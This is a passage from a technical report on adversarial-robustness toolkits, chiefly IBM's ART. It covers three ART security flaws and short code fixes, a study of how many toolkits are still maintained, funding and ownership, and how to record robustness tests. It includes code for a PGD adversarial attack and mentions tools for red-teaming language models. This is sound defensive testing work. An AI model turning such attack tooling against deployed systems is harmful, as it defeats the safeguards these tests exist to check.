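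CERT.hr and Red Hat score the loss-function flaw differently only because CERT.hr assumes that the attacker needs no account on the system, while Red Hat assumes the attacker needs an ordinary account with few privileges. Red Hat's assumption fits most companies better, because strangers can't usually edit a pipeline. But a web form that passes a visitor's text to the pipeline would justify CERT.hr's higher score.

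These scores measure how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. The GitHub Advisory Database's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) thru 1.20.1* (2026) also gives a forecast of the chance that someone will exploit the script flaw within 30 days. The forecast was in the 23rd percentile, meaning that most other known flaws were rated more likely to be exploited.

None of these records lists a fixed version. Red Hat's ticket, *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026), still had the status "new" in July 2026, and its field for a fixed version was empty. The latest known release, version 1.20.1, is affected.

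GitHub's advisory on the script flaw doesn't list ART's package name, so Dependabot, GitHub's service for warning developers about unsafe libraries, can't alert ART's users to it.

Red Hat's record of the loss-function flaw is contradictory. In the written statement, Red Hat calls the flaw important "as deployed in Red Hat OpenShift AI". The machine-readable part, updated in August 2026, lists four OpenShift AI components as unaffected because three don't contain the faulty code and the fourth never runs it. The list is probably right because it is more specific, but customers may want to confirm this with Red Hat.

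For the script flaw, Red Hat advises allowing only trusted people to create or change pipelines. This also helps with the loss-function flaw, but it isn't enough for the model-loading flaw, because an attacker who can write to the storage where the pipeline finds its models doesn't need to touch the pipeline. A team that can't wait for an official fix can change its own copy of the code. The repairs are short:

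```python
import ast

LOSSES = {"cross_entropy": torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss,
          "multi_margin": torch.nn.MultiMarginLoss}

loss = LOSSES[loss_name]()                   # accepts only the listed names
clip_values = ast.literal_eval(clip_text)    # reads numbers, can't call functions
weights = torch.load(path, weights_only=True)
model.load_state_dict(weights)
```

The last two lines load only the weights, so the network's architecture has to come from code the team trusts. If the supplier provides that code too, the test should run on an isolated machine without passwords or network access.

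### How many toolkits are still maintained

A flaw that takes four lines of code to fix can stay open for months if nobody is available to review the fix. Owotogbe and colleagues, whose counts of attacks and countermeasures appeared earlier, did their study, published in August 2026, mainly to find out how many robustness toolkits still have active developers.

The researchers started from 11 well-known toolkits, took 43 search terms from their descriptions and code, and searched GitHub for more toolkits. They inspected 334 candidates by hand and rejected 317, including course assignments, copies of other projects and code that only reproduced one paper. The remaining 17 brought the total to 28.

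They then classified each repository as it stood on 21 January 2026. A repository was active if its main branch had received at least one commit in the previous 180 days, archived if its owner had made it read-only, and inactive otherwise. The five active repositories were ART, LLMart, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware (which tests malware detectors) and ASTRA-RL, a new academic project. Another 22 were inactive, and one, Microsoft's PromptBench, was archived.

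GitHub stars were a poor guide to whether a toolkit was still being actively developed. CleverHans had 6,402 stars, more than any other toolkit in the study, but its last commit was in 2023. Users rarely remove a star, so the total keeps growing after development stops.

The study also compares the active and inactive groups over the previous two years. The median active repository had 144 commits, seven contributors and 16 closed issues (an issue is a bug report or request), while all three medians for the inactive group were zero. Six of the 12 comparisons still showed a statistically significant difference after a correction for multiple testing. Some of the differences are true almost by definition, since Owotogbe and colleagues used commits to decide which repositories were active. They rightly call the comparison exploratory.

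Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive toolkit may still be usable. AutoAttack's last commit was in 2023, but it is a standard test that is supposed to stay the same, and RobustBench still uses it to rank models. The 180-day rule also treats all commits alike, so a repository counts as active for another six months after a single spelling correction.

Inactivity matters more when a toolkit has a known fault. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD could return the wrong point in CleverHans 4.0.0, which was still the library's latest release in August 2026. In AttackBench, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD did nothing on batches of 128 images, and the library's last commit was in 2023. Developers can still use either library, but they should run the checks described earlier and shouldn't expect anyone to fix any faults they find.

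**Missing toolkits.** The sample leaves out garak, PyRIT and promptfoo, the main tools for testing language models. One likely reason is that the search terms came from older toolkits, which mostly attack image classifiers, while the newer tools' own descriptions use terms such as "vulnerability scanner" and "red teaming". The search also covered only Python repositories, and promptfoo is mostly written in TypeScript. If these three had been in the sample and counted as active, the active share would have been 26% instead of 18%. The study is therefore better evidence about toolkits like ART and CleverHans than about the whole field.

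### Two conflicting estimates of a toolkit's lifespan

Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long a toolkit stays active. They couldn't simply average the lifespans, because nobody knows yet how long the five active ones will last. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts every toolkit for as long as its history is known. If $d_i$ toolkits become inactive at age $t_i$, out of $n_i$ that have been followed to that age and are still active just before it, the estimated share still active at age $t$ is

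$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\Big(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\Big).$$

Suppose there are four toolkits. A stopped after one year, B is two years old and still active, C stopped after three years, and D is five years old and still active. When A stops, the estimate falls to $3/4=75\%$. B leaves the calculation at two years, because its third year hasn't happened yet. When C stops, only C and D are left, so the estimate halves to 37.5%.

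The study's text gives two sets of results for the real toolkits, and they conflict:

| | In the abstract-level results and conclusion | In a second passage on lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to inactivity | 3.39 years | 2.89 years |
| Still active after one year | 92.44% | 85.7% |
| Still active after five years | 30.42% | 25.5% |

Owotogbe and colleagues don't explain the difference. The medians are half a year apart, or almost exactly 180 days, and under the stated method a toolkit becomes inactive 180 days after its last commit. The 2.89 years may therefore come from an earlier calculation that used the date of the last commit itself. That calculation may also have included PromptBench, which the stated method leaves out, since 24 out of 28 is 85.7%.

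If so, the 3.39-year estimate is the one that matches the stated method, but it includes half a year of inactivity at the end. Under either estimate, half of the toolkits become inactive within about three and a half years, and fewer than a third stay active for five. If a company plans to sell a product for ten years, development of the toolkit used to test it will probably stop before sales do.

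The estimates are rough because they depend on only 27 or 28 repositories, and few of those are old enough to provide much data on the later years. The method also assumes that an inactive toolkit stays inactive, although a single new commit would make it active again.

### What maintainers spend their time on

Owotogbe and colleagues searched the toolkits' issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) for nine expressions to find out what kind of maintenance the toolkits need, and seven gave results. An issue or pull request can match several expressions, so the rows overlap.

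| Expression | Records found | Median days to close | Mean days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changelog | 530 | 1.5 | 24.9 |
| API | 320 | 4.9 | 54.4 |
| Deprecation | 104 | 2.4 | 22.1 |
| Refactor | 77 | 1.2 | 22.7 |
| Integration | 57 | 3.6 | 35.0 |
| Backward compatibility | 16 | 32.8 | 50.6 |
| Endpoint | 10 | 15.1 | 47.9 |

An API is the set of functions through which one program uses another, and deprecation is a warning that a function will soon be removed. Most of these records therefore concern keeping old code working as other software changes. For example, if PyTorch renames a function, the maintainers have to update every attack that calls it, and they may also need to support the old name for users who haven't upgraded.

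The 530 changelog records are less informative than their number suggests, because many may be library updates that Dependabot proposed automatically. These proposals usually quote the library's changelog, and a maintainer can approve one in a minute. Questions about backward compatibility took much longer to close, with a median of 33 days, but that figure comes from only 15 closed records.

Issues in ART took an average of 173.4 days to close, based on 903 closed issues. The other four active toolkits averaged less than 52 days, though ASTRA-RL had only one closed issue. Even inactive toolkits had lower averages than ART, at 149 days for Foolbox and about 80 for CleverHans and TextAttack.

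This doesn't necessarily mean that ART's maintainers are slow, because a few very old issues can raise an average a lot. If nine issues close within a week and one after five years, the mean is about 190 days. The study gives no median for ART. The comparison also covers only closed issues, so a project that leaves difficult bug reports open can still have a low average.

### Who pays for the work

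IBM released ART in 2018 and gave it to LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation, in June 2020. The foundation provides programme management, legal help, events and marketing. It later promoted ART to its highest level, "graduate", which requires wide adoption, contributions from several organisations and documented rules for making decisions. The foundation dates the promotion to December 2021, while Owotogbe and colleagues give February 2022.

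No single company has owned ART since the donation, but IBM still seems to have most of the responsibility for it. At the time of the promotion, the project leader was Beat Buesser of IBM Research, which describes its own team as leading the development. If IBM stopped working on ART, the foundation could maintain the name and website, but it would have to find other people to write the code.

An executive quoted in the foundation's announcement lists DARPA, the US military's research agency, among ART's contributors and adopters, alongside Intel, Microsoft, General Motors and several universities. The list doesn't show whether DARPA paid for any of the work.

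Most toolkits come from universities. Owotogbe and colleagues' table lists 20 academic toolkits, seven from companies and one from an individual, although the percentages in their text correspond to 22, five and one. In the table, three of the 20 academic toolkits (15%) and two of the seven company toolkits (29%) were active. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

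University projects often depend on a few researchers who need to publish papers. Once the paper is out or the grant ends, nobody may have time to answer bug reports. Maintenance can continue if a group keeps working on the subject. SecML-Torch and SecML-Malware, two of the three active academic toolkits, both come from a University of Cagliari laboratory that also produced AdversariaLib.

Companies can pay engineers to maintain a toolkit, but their priorities change. In the study, Microsoft's Counterfit was inactive and its PromptBench was the only archived toolkit, while the company was developing PyRIT and RAMPART for language models. URET, another IBM toolkit, had its last commit in 2024. Support from a large company is more reassuring if the company needs the toolkit for its own products, as Microsoft's red team does with PyRIT.

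Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI, which bought promptfoo, develops some of the models that promptfoo's users test. NVIDIA develops both garak and NeMo Guardrails, a filter that garak can test. Even without dishonest intent, an owner might give less priority to a new test that its own product fails.

Open code limits the damage an owner's bias can do, because anyone can read the test prompts and the instructions for the judge. An open-source licence also lets others continue from a copy, called a fork, if they dislike the owner's decisions, but a fork needs its own maintainers. A customer choosing between an OpenAI model and a competitor's can guard against bias with less work by running a second tool from a different owner.

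### The state of ART in 2026

ART's latest known release is 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025. ART counted as active under the 180-day rule in January 2026, but may no longer.

Beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026), from a site that tracks open-source projects, dates the last commit to 13 November 2025. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* dates the last push (an upload of commits to GitHub) to 12 December 2025, as does an index entry for Nicolae and colleagues' paper, checked on 9 June 2026. Both dates can be right, because a push may go to a side branch and leave the main one unchanged.

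A 180-day period starting on 13 November ends on 12 May 2026, the day NVD published the three security flaws. One starting on 12 December ends on 10 June. Unless someone had committed to the main branch by then, ART would now count as inactive, and at most four of the study's five active toolkits would still be active.

Published assessments of ART's activity differ. In May 2026, Beam called ART "dying" and scored its recent activity 0.1 out of 10. The Linux Foundation's undated project dashboard labeled it "active" and described it as having regular releases, although the latest known release is from July 2025. The dashboard rated the project's health as only "fair" because development was slow, and that rating left out security for lack of data.

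Downloads measure use, not maintenance, so ART's 27,716 downloads in 30 days don't show that Beam's label is too harsh. The dashboard's most useful figure is its count of active maintainers who can approve changes, which is three. Contributors from 126 organisations have worked on ART, but a new attack or security fix has to wait for one of these three people, whose median response time is 30 days.

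Companies can reasonably keep using ART for the attacks it already has, but those that depend on it should keep their own copy, test it with each new version of PyTorch, and decide in advance who would repair it.

### What to record when a result serves as evidence

If a company tells a regulator only that its model "was tested with ART", the regulator learns very little about the test, because the library's attacks, defaults and bugs have all changed between versions.

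Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the repository's address, the exact release or commit, the test date, the versions of the framework and other libraries, the settings, and any known limitations. They also recommend recording whether the toolkit was active, with the date and the rule used to decide. Others can check a statement such as "active on 21 January 2026 under the 180-day rule", unlike "actively maintained" on its own. They suggest storing this information in an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data and software that make up an AI system.

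For a robustness test, the record should also identify the model and the data by hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. A file name isn't enough, since someone may later save a retrained model under the same name. The code below repeats the PGD attack on the handwritten-digit classifier and saves most of what another person would need to check the result.

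```python
import hashlib, json, platform
from datetime import date
from importlib.metadata import version

def file_hash(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return hashlib.sha256(f.read()).hexdigest()

np.random.seed(0)
torch.manual_seed(0)
attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(classifier, eps=0.1, eps_step=0.01, max_iter=40)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test)
clean = classifier.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
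survived = clean & (classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test)

packages = ["adversarial-robustness-toolbox", "torch", "numpy"]
record = {
    "date": date.today().isoformat(),
    "python": platform.python_version(),
    "versions": {p: version(p) for p in packages},
    "files": {p: file_hash(p) for p in ["digits.pt", "digits_test.npz"]},
    "attack": {p: str(getattr(attack, p, None)) for p in attack.attack_params},
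    "clip_values": [0.0, 1.0],
    "preprocessing": [0.1307, 0.3081],
    "survived": survived.tolist(),
}
with open("robustness.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(record, f, indent=2)
np.save("x_adv.npy", x_adv)
```

The line that begins with `"attack"` saves the defaults as well as the settings the developer chose, because maintainers can change a default without anyone editing the script. If the developer had recorded only the budget and the number of steps for ART's Auto-PGD, nobody could tell later whether the attack had started from one random point or five.

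Saving the result for each image is more useful than saving only the overall score. If a stronger attack appears in 2028, the developer can run it on only the images that survived the 2026 attacks and combine the results. Overall scores can't be combined this way because they don't show which images each attack broke.

The altered images are worth keeping too, because they are ordinary arrays of numbers that any future framework can read. Even if ART no longer runs in 2029, the regulator can feed the images to the model and confirm that it fails on them. Images on which the attack failed are weaker evidence, because a different attack might have succeeded.

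For a test of a language model, the record should instead contain every prompt and reply, the judge's instructions and verdicts, and the exact versions of the model under test, the attacker model and the judge. If the model runs on another company's servers, the developer may not be able to repeat the test after that company updates or withdraws the model. The saved replies may then be the only evidence left, but someone can still apply a better judge to the old conversations.

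To make the test repeatable, the developer can store the software environment in a container, a package that includes the toolkit, the framework and all the other libraries. A list of version numbers is smaller but works only while the old versions can still be downloaded. A container also preserves every security flaw in the software, including the three in ART if the Kubeflow component is included, so anyone who opens it in 2029 should use a machine without network access.
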